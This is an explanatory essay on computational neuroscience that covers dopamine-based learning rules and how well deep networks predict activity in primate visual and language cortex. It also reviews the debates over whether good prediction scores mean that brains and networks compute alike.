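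The best-established teaching signal in the brain is much cruder. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys and found that they fired in response to unexpected juice. Once a cue reliably predicted the juice, the neurons fired at the cue instead, and if the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped below its normal rate. This pattern matches the reward prediction error in reinforcement learning theory, which is the reward received minus the reward expected. If an animal expects 0.6 of a drop on average and gets a whole one, the error is +0.4, and if it gets none, the error is −0.6.

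A synapse can use this signal through a "three-factor" rule:

Δw = η × (recent joint activity of the two cells) × (reward prediction error)

A three-factor rule combines the joint activity in Hebb's rule with a third factor that determines whether the connection strengthens or weakens. Dopamine often arrives after the action that led to it, so the synapse needs an eligibility trace like the one in e-prop. In 2014, Sho Yagishita and colleagues found something like this in mouse brain slices, where dopamine enlarged the spines of recently active synapses only if it arrived between about 0.3 and 2 seconds after the input. The rule needs no weight transport or backward sweep, and dopamine neurons can signal negative errors by firing below their usual rate.

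The trouble with learning through neuromodulators is that every synapse gets the same signal. Suppose a network has 1,000 equally important weights, and each varies slightly at random from trial to trial. The effect of any one weight on the reward is then about 3% of the total variation (1/√1,000 ≈ 0.03). Picking out that effect from the rest takes something like 1,000 trials, and with a million weights it takes something like a million. Harnett says that learning this way "works, but it's inefficient". von Hünerbein and colleagues add that neuromodulators usually act slowly.

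Dopamine signalling is not entirely uniform. Flies, for example, have separate dopamine neurons for reward and punishment. Dopamine may also be involved in the signals that Francioni and colleagues found, since earlier studies link it to learning with brain-computer interfaces. But a chemical released over a wide area could hardly have opposite effects on neighbouring P+ and P− neurons by itself. Local circuits would have to turn the general signal into specific ones, and how they would do so is unknown.

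de Haan (2024), in *Biological evidence that the cortex does not implement backpropagation*, argues for target-based learning. De Haan and three co-authors built networks of model neurons that receive their teaching signals at the apical dendrite, and trained them by backpropagation or by target learning. Activity in the target-learning networks resembled calcium recordings from the cortex before and during spontaneous reactivations, and activity in the backpropagation networks did not. The team also tested their neuron model on layer 5 cells in slices of mouse cortex, and found as predicted that apical input raises the firing rate and guides changes at the lower synapses. That is awkward for pure backpropagation, in which the teaching signal changes the weights but leaves the unit's activity alone. The work is a conference abstract, though, and its conclusion that the cortex doesn't use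 any variant of backpropagation is a lot to rest on a comparison between two simulated networks.

An experiment modelled on the two-weight network could distinguish these theories. Researchers would change the strength of the connection between a neuron and a second neuron through which alone it influences the screen. This connection corresponds to w₂. Under a broadcast rule, the change would affect the first neuron's teaching signal only through its effect on the reward. Under backpropagation, the signal would grow or shrink with the strength of the connection, and would reverse if the second neuron's effect on the screen were reversed. Under target-based learning, the first neuron's firing would also shift towards a better value before its synapses changed.

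## How well do deep networks predict brain activity and perception?

A brain and a deep network could learn by different rules and still represent the world in similar ways. To test this, researchers give both the same pictures, sounds or sentences and measure how well the network's internal activity predicts the brain's recorded responses, which is called the network's brain predictivity. Most of this work concerns the ventral stream, the chain of areas in the primate cortex that does most to recognise objects. It runs from V1, where many cells respond to edges, through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where some cells respond mainly to faces or to chairs.

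### From recordings to a score

Laboratories differ in the details, but the usual procedure for pictures is:

1. Show an animal a few thousand pictures and record from many neurons. Show each picture many times and average the responses, because a neuron responds slightly differently each time.
2. Run the same pictures through a trained network, leaving its weights alone, and store the activity of the units in one layer.
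3. For each neuron, take most of the pictures (often 90%) and find the weighted sum of the units' activities that best matches the neuron's responses.
4. Use this weighted sum to predict the neuron's responses to the remaining pictures, and calculate the correlation between the predicted and recorded responses.
5. Divide the correlation by the noise ceiling, the highest correlation any model could reach given how much the recordings vary.

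The weighted sum is necessary because no unit in the network corresponds to a particular neuron. It is linear, so it can combine the units' activities but does no complex computation of its own. A layer often has more units than there are pictures, so unrestricted weights could fit the first set of pictures perfectly and fail on the rest. To prevent this, researchers usually penalise large weights. They should also choose the layer without using the test pictures, since trying every layer on them and reporting the best one inflates the score.

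Researchers estimate the ceiling by measuring how well repeated recordings of the same neuron agree. Suppose each picture appeared 50 times, and a neuron's averages over 25 of the presentations correlate at 0.39 with its averages over the other 25. The average over all 50 is more reliable than either half. Its reliability, by the standard formula 2r/(1 + r), is 0.78/1.39, or about 0.56, which is how well it would correlate with a second, equally noisy average. A perfect model has no noise of its own, so its predictions would correlate with the 50-presentation average at the square root of 0.56, or about 0.75.

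Suppose a network's predictions correlate at 0.45 with the neuron's average responses. Dividing by 0.75 gives a score of 0.6. Squaring that score gives the share of the explainable variance that the network accounts for, which is 36%. Some papers report the correlation and others the variance explained, so a score of 0.6 in one can be the same result as 36% in another.

Real ceilings are often close to this. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compares 162 networks with recordings from IT in two macaques and gives median ceilings of 0.71 and 0.83. But it kept only the 298 of 576 recording sites whose responses were repeatable enough, so the scores describe about half of the sites.

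Another method compares patterns of similarity. For every pair of pictures, researchers measure how differently a group of neurons responds to the two, then do the same for a layer of the network. Suppose the neurons' responses to two faces differ by 0.2, and their responses to a chair differ from those to the faces by 0.8 and 0.9. If the corresponding differences in the network are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, the match is perfect by rank, because both put the three pairs in the same order. With 64 objects there are 2,016 pairs to compare. The method needs no fitting, so a network can't score well just because a weighted sum picks out its few useful units. But it doesn't show how well the network predicts any single neuron.

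### How networks trained on tasks took the lead

By the early 2010s, neuroscientists could predict the responses of V1 cells fairly well with models of edge detectors, but their models of V4 and IT did poorly. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues first looked for networks that were good at recognising objects, then checked whether those networks resembled the brain.

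Researchers recorded from 168 sites in inferior temporal cortex (IT) and 128 in visual area V4 while two macaques viewed 5,760 images of animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables. The objects varied widely in position, size and angle, and appeared against unrelated backgrounds. The researchers then tested thousands of small convolutional networks on the same images. Networks that recognised the objects better also predicted IT responses better. The correlation between recognition and prediction was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen designs and 0.78 among networks whose designs were optimised for recognition. The networks best at recognition predicted IT responses as well as networks whose designs were optimised to predict those responses.

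Yamins and colleagues next built a larger, four-layer network, using pictures of entirely different objects to choose its design. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below explained 51.7% in V4, compared with 34.1% for the best alternative. A hypothetical model with perfect knowledge of each object's category predicted IT less well than the network and explained almost nothing in V4, so the network's success came from more than categorizing objects correctly.

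This study used brain data only to fit the final weighted sums, so its result supported the theory that neurons in IT respond as they do because the visual system is organised around recognising objects. In the same year, according to *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026), Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte extended the comparison to people, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through blood oxygen. They found that networks trained with labelled pictures matched IT much better than networks trained without labels. Networks that learn without labels have since caught up, which makes it harder to claim that naming objects is the goal that shaped the visual cortex.

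*Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) gave researchers a common test for comparing these networks. It averaged how well a network predicted the responses of 88 neurons in V4, how well it predicted those of 168 neurons in IT, and how closely its behaviour matched people's. For the behavioural part, 1,472 volunteers saw a picture for a tenth of a second and chose which of two objects it had shown. A network scored well on this part if the same pictures were hard for it and for the volunteers.

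Across all the networks, ImageNet accuracy and the combined score had a correlation of 0.92, but the relationship was not statistically significant among networks with at least 70% accuracy. CORnet-S, a shallow network with loops, ranked in the top three despite being far from the most accurate. PNASNet, the most accurate network tested at 82.9%, predicted people's behaviour considerably worse than the older ResNet-101.

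Researchers soon applied the method to language. In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) tested how well 43 language models predicted three sets of recordings from people's language areas. GPT2-xl, a transformer from 2019, was the best or among the best at predicting each set.

| What people did | Signal | Noise ceiling | Score of GPT2-xl |
|---|---|---|---|
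| Read short passages, a sentence at a time | fMRI | 0.32 | Close to 100% of the ceiling |
| Read sentences, a word at a time | Electrodes on the brain's surface | 0.17 | Close to 100% of the ceiling |
| Listened to five-minute stories | fMRI | 0.20 | 32% of the ceiling |

Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better, with a correlation of 0.44, but performance on other language tasks showed no such relationship. The researchers concluded that the brain's language system is itself optimised for prediction.

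The near-perfect scores are less impressive than they sound because the ceilings are low. With a ceiling of 0.32, even a perfect model would account for only about 10% of the variance in the recordings, and with a ceiling of 0.17, only about 3%. The models captured the small part of the signal that was repeatable in those experiments, and cleaner recordings could reveal differences that noise had hidden. The result for stories is weak both in absolute terms and relative to its ceiling. A score of 32% of a 0.20 ceiling is a raw correlation of about 0.06, and because the 32% is a ratio of correlations, it amounts to only about 10% of the explainable variance.

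### Does better AI still mean better prediction?

The weakening that Brain-Score picked up in 2018 has since become a central dispute. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, argue that progress in AI no longer produces better models of primate vision and may be producing worse ones. They use three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the network has to match | Where the trend turned |
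|---|---|---|
| Brain-Score, IT part | How strongly IT neurons respond to each picture | At about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where the best networks explained about half the variance |
| Image-mapped IT recordings | How IT neurons respond as a monkey looks at different parts of a picture | At TResNet, a fast version of ResNet |
| ClickMe | Which parts of a picture people mark as important for recognising the object | At a ResNet trained to resist misleading images, which captured about 50% of the variance in people's choices |

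On all three, the match improved with accuracy up to the turning point and then got worse. For the comparison with image-mapped recordings, Linsley and colleagues tested hundreds of networks from a public library, of which 111 were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. EVA-02, a 2023 network more accurate than people, matched IT no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019. Below the turning point, more accurate networks and those with more training data tended to match IT better. Above it, nothing about a network's design or training explained how well it matched IT.

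Highly accurate networks may rely on cues that people hardly use, such as backgrounds, textures and even watermarks. In an experiment that supports this idea, networks were trained to classify objects using the parts of the picture that people mark in ClickMe. These "harmonized" networks matched inferotemporal cortex (IT) significantly better. The problem therefore seems to be what the networks learn from internet pictures, and deep networks can still be good models.

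Their comparison has a weakness, which is that networks from a public library differ in many ways at once. The trend also follows the best-matching networks at each level of accuracy, so a few models can have a lot of influence on it. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, avoided the first problem by training more than 600 networks themselves, varying the size of the network and the number of training pictures separately. They fitted these curves to the corrected scores:

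- Brain areas: S = 0.48 − 0.55·C^(−0.16)
- Behaviour: S = 1 − 1.4·C^(−0.06)

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of ten trillion operations. As C grows, the score for brain areas approaches a limit of 0.48, while the score for behaviour approaches a perfect 1. Halving the remaining gap to the limit takes about 76 times as much computation for brain areas, because 2^(1/0.16) is about 76, and roughly 100,000 times as much for behaviour. The prediction of perfect agreement with human behaviour is therefore an extrapolation far beyond any network trained in the study.

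The limit of 0.48 partly reflects the recordings. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, repeated the exercise on eight datasets from monkeys and people. They again found that scores level off as training grows, and that very different designs end up at similar levels. But the scores also rose steadily with the number of recorded responses available for fitting the weighted sum. The table gives their corrected correlations for the six largest datasets, first with an ordinary weighted sum and then with a more flexible map that has an attention step shared between individuals:

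| Recording | Weighted sum | Shared attention map |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes in macaque visual areas | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| fMRI, natural scenes | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| fMRI, photographs of objects | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Magnetic fields outside the head (MEG) | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Voltages on the scalp (EEG), second dataset | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| EEG, first dataset | 0.25 | 0.26 |

A score of 0.80 corresponds to roughly 64% of the explainable variance, so networks now predict large sets of recordings from single sites quite well. The shared map does slightly better on average, with less than a tenth as many weights. This suggests that much of the relationship between a network and a brain is common to different individuals.

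The team also tested whether brain recordings could improve the networks. They alternated training on ImageNet with training to predict brain responses. The average score of one vision transformer (a transformer that processes patches of a picture much as a language model processes words) rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. The gain is tiny, but training on one dataset usually improved the scores on others, including recordings of a different type from different people, so the networks learned something that was not specific to one experiment.

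Gokce and colleagues found a plateau, while Linsley and colleagues found a decline. I trust the plateau more because it comes from controlled training and appears in all eight datasets, but the decline could still be real for the networks that AI companies build. Neither result suggests that larger networks and more internet pictures will be enough to produce a good model of the visual cortex.

Some studies still report gains. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained versions of Meta's DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns without labels. Larger versions predicted fMRI responses better:

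| Version | Weights | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 0.096 |
| Base | 86 million | 0.101 |
| Large | 300 million | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

These correlations are low because they are averages over much of the cortex without a correction for noise. The best single location reached 0.45. Each version has roughly four times as many weights as the one before, but the gains shrink from 0.005 to 0.004 to 0.002, so even these results suggest that the correlation is levelling off. The improvements were largest in the higher areas, including parts of the prefrontal cortex, and small in V1 and V2, so a study that measured only the visual areas could easily miss them.

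In the same study, Raugel and colleagues found evidence that the kind of experience matters. They trained three identical networks on 10 million images each, one on ordinary photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. The network trained on ordinary photographs matched the brain best. The networks' layers also followed the order of processing in the cortex. Early layers best predicted the first responses after a picture appeared, and late layers best predicted later ones.

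### Hearing and language

Task-trained networks outperformed earlier models in hearing, as they did in vision. Alexander Kell and colleagues (2018) trained a network to recognise speech and music, and it predicted responses in the auditory cortex better than the standard model, which treats each location in the cortex as a filter for certain frequencies and rhythms. *The application of eXplainable artificial intelligence in studying cognition* notes that the improvement held in both the primary auditory cortex and the areas beyond it.

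*Functional Whole-Brain Models* (Senden, Dalla Porta and colleagues, 2026) cites a more recent network that converts sound into speech and then language, and that accurately predicts activity across the brain's language areas during everyday conversations. The paper notes that the network's design doesn't reflect biology. Conversation is a harder test than the isolated sentences used in 2021, because nobody controls what the speakers say. Larger models have improved predictions more clearly for language than for vision. A 2023 study by Richard Antonello and colleagues found that fMRI predictions kept improving as language models grew to tens of billions of weights.

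### Digital twins

The networks discussed so far learned a task first, and most used brain data only in the final weighted sum. Researchers can also fit a network directly to recordings to make a digital twin of real neurons, much as TwinProp's deep network is a twin of a simulated neuron. This requires a lot of data, and most twins so far model the visual cortex of mice, where researchers can record from thousands of neurons at once.

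When a task-trained network predicts a neuron's activity, that is evidence for a theory of what the neuron is for. A twin can predict the same activity without any such theory, and it is useful mainly because researchers can experiment on it.

*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025) describes a network trained to predict how the mouse visual cortex responds to natural videos. It also predicted responses to noise patterns and still images, which are very different from its training data. Part of the network, called the core, is shared across mice. When the researchers kept this core and fitted only the rest of the network to a new mouse, they needed little data, and the network predicted responses better than one whose core was trained on that mouse alone. *OmniMouse* (2026) applies the same idea at a much larger scale, using 150 billion tokens,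 or small chunks, of neural data.

Digital twins allow experiments that would take too long to run on an animal. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports using twins to search more than a million pictures for the ones that most excite or suppress each neuron. Showing a monkey a million pictures for a tenth of a second each, with equal gaps, would take about 56 hours, even without repeats. The conclusions depend on the twins' predictions. There is some reason to trust these, because in earlier studies researchers showed living animals the pictures that a twin had identified and confirmed that they strongly excite the neurons.

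A twin may still get particular properties wrong. In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, a twin agreed well with direct measurements of which orientation each neuron prefers and which neurons respond alike. But it tended to place the spot on the screen that a neuron responds to closer to the centre than the standard method did. The error might be in the twin or in the standard method, which assumes that neurons respond linearly.

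More seriously, a digital twin can predict each neuron well and still miss something important that the neurons do together. The twins in *Anatomically inspired digital twins capture hierarchical object representations in visual cortex* (Luconi, Liscai and colleagues, 2025) predicted single neurons well and reproduced simple differences between areas, such as neurons in higher areas responding to a larger patch of the visual field. But they failed to reproduce how groups of neurons represent an object in the same way when its appearance changes. The twins improved when the team linked each brain area to a different depth of the network instead of predicting every area from the last layer.

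*Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* reports that networks trained only on human fMRI responses rivalled the best task-trained networks at predicting activity in areas that specialise in faces, bodies, written words and places. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained one network on V1 to V4 together and another with a separate branch for each area (*Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*). The branched network predicted the responses accurately without arranging the areas in a hierarchy. This weakens one argument for task-trained networks, that their layers match the brain's areas in order, because accurate prediction does not require such a match. Networks can also predict equally well for different reasons. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) gives cases in which a trained and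 an untrained network score alike but capture different parts of the brain's response.

### Do networks make the same mistakes as people?

Brain recordings show only part of how similar two visual systems are. If a network processes images as people do, it should also make mistakes on the same ones. Ordinary photographs are a poor test because people and networks both make few mistakes on them, so researchers blur the pictures, add noise, reduce the contrast or swap the textures.

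They use two measures. Error consistency is the degree to which two observers get the same pictures right and wrong, beyond what chance would produce:

(observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person and a network each get 80% of the pictures right. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of the pictures and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, the error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Misclassification agreement is a stricter measure. It is how often they give the same wrong answer, such as calling a blurred cat a dog, on the pictures that both get wrong.

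Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, applied both measures to people and networks that sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories. The pictures covered 65 combinations of distortion and strength. Earlier studies often averaged over all strengths, which mixes slightly blurred pictures with ones nobody can recognise. Xu and colleagues instead grouped the pictures by how much the distortion lowered people's accuracy, and set aside those on which people did no better than chance. They also compared people with one another to find out how much agreement to expect.

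On moderately distorted pictures, the errors of convolutional networks were more human-like than those of vision transformers, although the transformers were usually more accurate on clear pictures. On severely distorted pictures, the transformers were more human-like, and the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero for blur and noise. Networks trained on pictures together with text did well at both levels of distortion. Their training may give them some of the knowledge about objects that people use to interpret an unclear picture, though the study didn't test this. These networks were versions of CLIP (2021) and BLIP (2022), so newer ones may behave differently.

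No network agreed with people nearly as closely as people agree with one another. People's errors on moderately distorted pictures were fairly consistent, and several networks approached the human level on the stricter measure for some distortions. So people and networks make the same mistakes on certain pictures, perhaps because the distortion makes one object look like another. They differ more in which pictures they get wrong.

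This is in tension with Gokce and Schrimpf's finding that behavioural scores keep rising as networks grow. However, their test used 240 pictures of objects on cluttered backgrounds, without blur or noise, and a network can come to share people's difficulties with clutter while responding differently to distorted pictures. The ClickMe results are another reason not to rely on such scores alone, since the most accurate networks have come to rely less on the parts of a picture that people consider important. For distorted pictures, the best predictor of one person's errors is still another person's errors.

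## Does good prediction mean that brain and network work alike?

A network that predicts a neuron's responses to new pictures must have something in common with that neuron. Many researchers conclude that the two work in similar ways, and their argument usually runs like this:

1. A network's internal activity predicts brain responses to stimuli that played no part in the fitting.
2. It predicts them better than any rival model does.
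3. The best explanation for this is that the network and the brain compute similar things in similar steps.

The weak point is the third step, because two systems can agree on a set of pictures for other reasons. Suppose a neuron responds to an object's shape, while a unit in a network responds only to surface texture. Shape and texture go together in photographs, since cat-shaped things usually have fur. If they correlate at 0.9 across the pictures, the unit will correlate at 0.9 with the neuron and account for 81% of its variance. Testing on held-out pictures doesn't help, because shape and texture go together in those too. On pictures where they vary independently, the unit would not predict the neuron's responses at all.

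### Findings that networks miss

This problem is central to the best-known attack on deep networks as models of vision, *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2022). In it, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks don't test which features produce a good score. They also argue that deep networks explain almost none of the findings from controlled psychology experiments, in which the experimenter changes one thing at a time.

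One such finding concerns overall shape. In 2018 Nicholas Baker and colleagues cut up silhouettes of objects and rearranged the pieces, which kept the local features but destroyed the overall shape. People's accuracy fell to 28%, while convolutional networks gave the same labels as before. When the researchers instead made small changes all along the outline, people had no difficulty but the networks failed.

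People can judge, out of the corner of an eye, whether the lower of two short vertical lines sits slightly to the left or right of the upper one. A square around the lines makes this much harder, an effect called crowding. Adding a row of squares on both sides makes it easier again, probably because the squares group into a pattern of their own and the lines stand apart from it. Adrien Doerig and colleagues tested convolutional networks on this task in 2020 and found that adding squares never made it easier for them.

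People are also very sensitive to how the parts of an object relate to one another. They notice more readily when a part moves from above another to below it than when it moves just as far without changing the relation. Gaurav Malhotra, a co-author of the critique, and his colleagues found that convolutional networks were equally sensitive to both kinds of change. Even after training on objects that differed only in the relations between their parts, the networks didn't become sensitive to relations in general.

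These tests mostly used convolutional networks that had learned to label photographs, and some of the gaps have since narrowed. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the shape about 96% of the time, while ResNet-50 chose it 22% of the time. By 2023 a vision transformer with 22 billion weights chose the shape 87% of the time.

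That test only measures a preference, so a network could pass it by recognizing texture poorly. Doshi (2025) describes a stricter test in which the same 16 square patches form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network that only tallies local texture can't classify both images correctly. The best of the 86 networks tested were transformers trained without labels or on pictures paired with text, so some networks now use the arrangement of parts.

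Current vision networks also fail to reproduce an aftereffect of motion. After people watch something move for a while, a stationary object seems to lie slightly off its true position. Kar (2026), in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks*, reports the same shift in recordings from monkey IT, although the image reaching the eye had not changed. Feedforward networks, networks with loops and recent video networks all encoded the object's position accurately, and none showed the shift. A transformation based on how IT adapts was enough to produce it, so what these networks lack may be a fairly simple dependence on recent input.

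### One theory or a language for theories

Defenders of deep networks deny that any of these failures refutes the approach. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, say that each network expresses a particular hypothesis, and that its failures help researchers form a better one. They want models that account for behaviour and brain activity both in natural conditions and in laboratory experiments. They say psychological theories usually can't serve as such models because these theories don't perform visual tasks or make predictions for arbitrary pictures.

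This defence is reasonable, but anyone who uses it can't also cite high scores as evidence that deep networks in general resemble the brain. Large enough networks can approximate almost any function, so researchers can express nearly any theory of vision as a network, including false ones. A network's success or failure is then evidence only about that network.

In *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2023) judge work with deep networks by a standard from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Lakatos held that scientists can't refute the core of a research programme directly, but they can ask whether the programme is progressive, meaning that it keeps leading to new predictions that turn out to be right, or whether its supporters only patch it up after each failure. Doerig and colleagues consider work with deep networks highly progressive.

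By this standard the record is mixed. Training networks on object recognition gave better predictions of IT than any before, which is the sort of success Lakatos had in mind. The improvement in shape preference is harder to classify, because it came mostly from larger networks and more pictures, and no theory of human vision had predicted it. Predictions of IT are no longer improving much.

In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers and colleagues complain that many of their critics misread them. They never proposed abandoning deep networks. The first of their four recommended approaches is to keep working with networks that recognise photographs, and to change the networks' design and training until they reproduce the psychological findings. But they reject the rule that a model must be able to process photographs before anyone takes it seriously, and call that ability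 "a perk, not a barrier to entry".

Bowers and colleagues give the example of JIM, a 1992 network that recognises only simple line drawings. It builds up a description of an object's parts and how they relate, and it reproduces people's sensitivity to those relations. It would do badly on Brain-Score, if the test could be run on it. Bowers and colleagues also point out that networks with very different designs and training goals score about equally on the usual benchmarks, so the scores can't be used to tell which design or goal the brain shares.

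That last point is the strongest in the exchange, and it doesn't depend on any particular failure. Their case for models like JIM is weaker, because a designer who builds parts and relations into a network has assumed much of what the experiments found, and recognising line drawings doesn't require solving the hard problem of finding the parts in a cluttered scene.

### Checking for simpler explanations

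If a high score can come from a simpler feature that accompanies the interesting one, researchers should measure how much it predicts alone. Loke, Soerensen and colleagues did this for vision in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures* (2024). They recorded scalp voltages from 57 people who looked at 200 pictures in three versions: the original, the object without its background, and a scrambled version that kept the textures but contained no recognisable object. Each version appeared 20 times, for a tenth of a second each time.

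They then ran the pictures through five networks, including a vision transformer. They used each network's activity for either the original or the scrambled pictures to predict the responses to the originals. Activity for the scrambled pictures predicted those responses almost as well. Very little of what these networks captured in the recordings required an object to be present.

*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) makes the same case, and notes that improving a network's accuracy at recognising objects doesn't reliably improve its predictions of neural responses. The texture account would explain this, because a network can get better at recognising objects by using shape, which doesn't improve its predictions if the part of the neural signal it predicts reflects texture.

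Loke and colleagues think the networks and the human visual cortex may really share texture-like representations of objects, since other studies have found such representations in the cortex. This similarity would be narrower than a shared way of recognising objects, because people can tell a cat from a scrambled cat. The result is limited because scalp voltages blur together the activity of large areas, and because the method that scrambled the pictures itself relies on a deep network, so it preserves the features that such networks extract.

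In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) compared how a range of convolutional networks represent textures with how people perceive them, and found a mismatch. This suggests that a network can share texture information with the visual cortex without grouping textures as a person would.

Researchers have put language models to a similar test. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the three sets of recordings that earlier researchers had used to show how well GPT2-xl predicts activity in language areas. They focused on the brain scans of people reading short passages, where the model had come close to the noise ceiling.

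The signal in brain scans changes slowly, so the responses to neighbouring sentences resemble each other whatever their content. The original analysis split the sentences at random, which often put one sentence of a passage in the fitting set and the next in the test set. Feghhi and colleagues constructed a feature that encoded only which sentences were close together in time, and it predicted the responses better than the language models did.

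They then kept neighbouring sentences together when splitting the data into training and test sets. Untrained language models, which had scored surprisingly well in the original study, now predicted nothing beyond what sentence length and position in the passage did. For trained models, most of the score came from length, position and the meanings of individual words, with pronouns replaced by what they referred to. Context and sentence structure added a little.

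Position also matters in the other recordings. Electrodes on the brain's surface show that activity in language areas builds up over a sentence, so a feature that only counts words predicts part of the signal. This raises the prediction score of any model that keeps track of word order, as transformers do.

The reanalysis removes most of the support for the idea that the transformer's design is inherently brain-like. It weakens the case for trained models less, because word meanings are an important part of understanding language, and a model that represents them as the brain does has something real in common with it. But a table of word meanings can do that without predicting the next word, so the high scores are poor evidence that the brain's language system is built for prediction. Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth similarly suggest that language models match the brain because their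 representations are general enough to suit many tasks, and that the task they were trained on matters less.

### The dispute over grid cells

The same question arises when a network develops a pattern found in the brain without being fitted to neural recordings. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. Each fires whenever the animal crosses one of many places that form a triangular lattice across the floor. In 2018 two groups trained networks to track position from speed and direction, and found units with grid-like firing. Because nobody had built a lattice into the networks, it seemed to be the natural solution to navigation for both brains and networks.

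In 2022 Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks of many different designs to track position. Most learned the task, but few developed grid cells. Whether a network developed them depended on how the researchers had encoded the correct position it had to report.

The designs that worked best trained the network to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, each with a bump of activity at one location and a ring of suppression around it. The width of the ring sets a wavelength, which units in the network tend to adopt. If their activity can't be negative, the most efficient pattern with a single wavelength is a triangular lattice. A plain bump has no such wavelength and produces no lattice.

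Schaeffer and colleagues argued that place cells in real animals don't have these rings, so the modellers had steered the networks towards grid cells. The spacing of the lattice also followed the width the designer chose, whereas a rat has several groups of grid cells with different spacings. Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and colleagues replied that their theory had already predicted which conditions would produce grid cells, and that most of the 11,000 networks failed because they didn't meet those conditions.

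Both sides agree that a lattice appears only under special conditions, but they dispute whether it is reasonable to assume those conditions hold in the brain. Until someone shows that it is, the networks are evidence only that a particular training target produces grid cells. Thousands of networks learned to navigate without grid cells, so they are not evidence that navigation produces them.

A trained network's resemblance to the brain is most informative when researchers report how many of the networks that learned the task show it. If 90% do, the task probably explains the resemblance, but if only 5% do, the explanation is something else that those networks have in common.

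### Do capable systems converge?

Some researchers expect brains and networks to resemble each other. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on large and varied data come to represent the world in the same way, whatever their design, because they are all learning about the same reality. They count the match with brains as support and attribute it to similar tasks and data. Evolution shaped human vision to separate, detect and classify objects, which is also what engineers train networks to do.

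There is good evidence for a shared core. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* breaks down the similarities between objects in each of 162 networks into a small number of dimensions, then counts how often each dimension appears in the other networks. The common dimensions are easier to interpret than those found in only one network, and they depend more on what an object is than on how it looks. Networks with more of them better predict both IT activity and people's similarity judgements. Neither the design, the training data nor the size of a network explains which dimensions become common.

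Evidence from brain scans supports the same conclusion. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* reports that vision networks match the cortex best where different people's responses to scenes are most alike.

Measures of similarity can exaggerate this, however. *Dogs aren't Cars* shows that one of the most popular, centered kernel alignment, mixes up two kinds of agreement. Any two networks that can tell dogs from cars will represent one dog as more like another dog than like a car, but they may differ completely in which two dogs they represent as most alike. If the pictures cover many categories, the first kind of agreement dominates the score. In this study, the networks with the least capacity aligned most closely, which is the opposite of what one would expect if networks converged as they became more capable.

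The usual brain scores only measure how well a network predicts the brain, so they can miss features that the network has and the brain lacks. If a network represents ten independent features of a picture and a brain area represents four of them, a weighted sum of the network's features predicts the brain area perfectly. The network gets a perfect score, even though the brain area can't predict the network's other six features.

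Networks seem to have features that IT lacks. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, describes a study by Muzellec and Kar that found it harder to predict networks from IT than IT from networks. The extra features may be fragile ones that happen to help with the training pictures. In support of this, networks trained to resist misleading images, which have to give up fragile features, were easier to predict from the brain.

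Mineault thinks this is compatible with a shared core. Suppose five dimensions account for 95% of the variation in a network's activity and five hundred account for the other 5%. The five hundred will barely affect a measure that weights dimensions by how much they vary, so a network can look nearly identical to a brain even when the brain lacks most of the network's dimensions.

If networks were bound to converge on the brain, neuroscientists could wait for better AI and study that. Mineault, who treats convergence as the default, argues that researchers should now study where brains and capable networks diverge, since those differences may reveal constraints specific to brains.

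A rival view from 2026 takes its name from *Umwelt*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as it exists for a particular animal. A tick and a bat in the same wood, for example, respond to different things. If representations depend on an organism's senses, body and needs, two systems will have similar representations only to the extent that they share these, and there is no single representation for all systems to converge on. Networks might resemble one another largely because engineers trained them on similar kinds of pictures.

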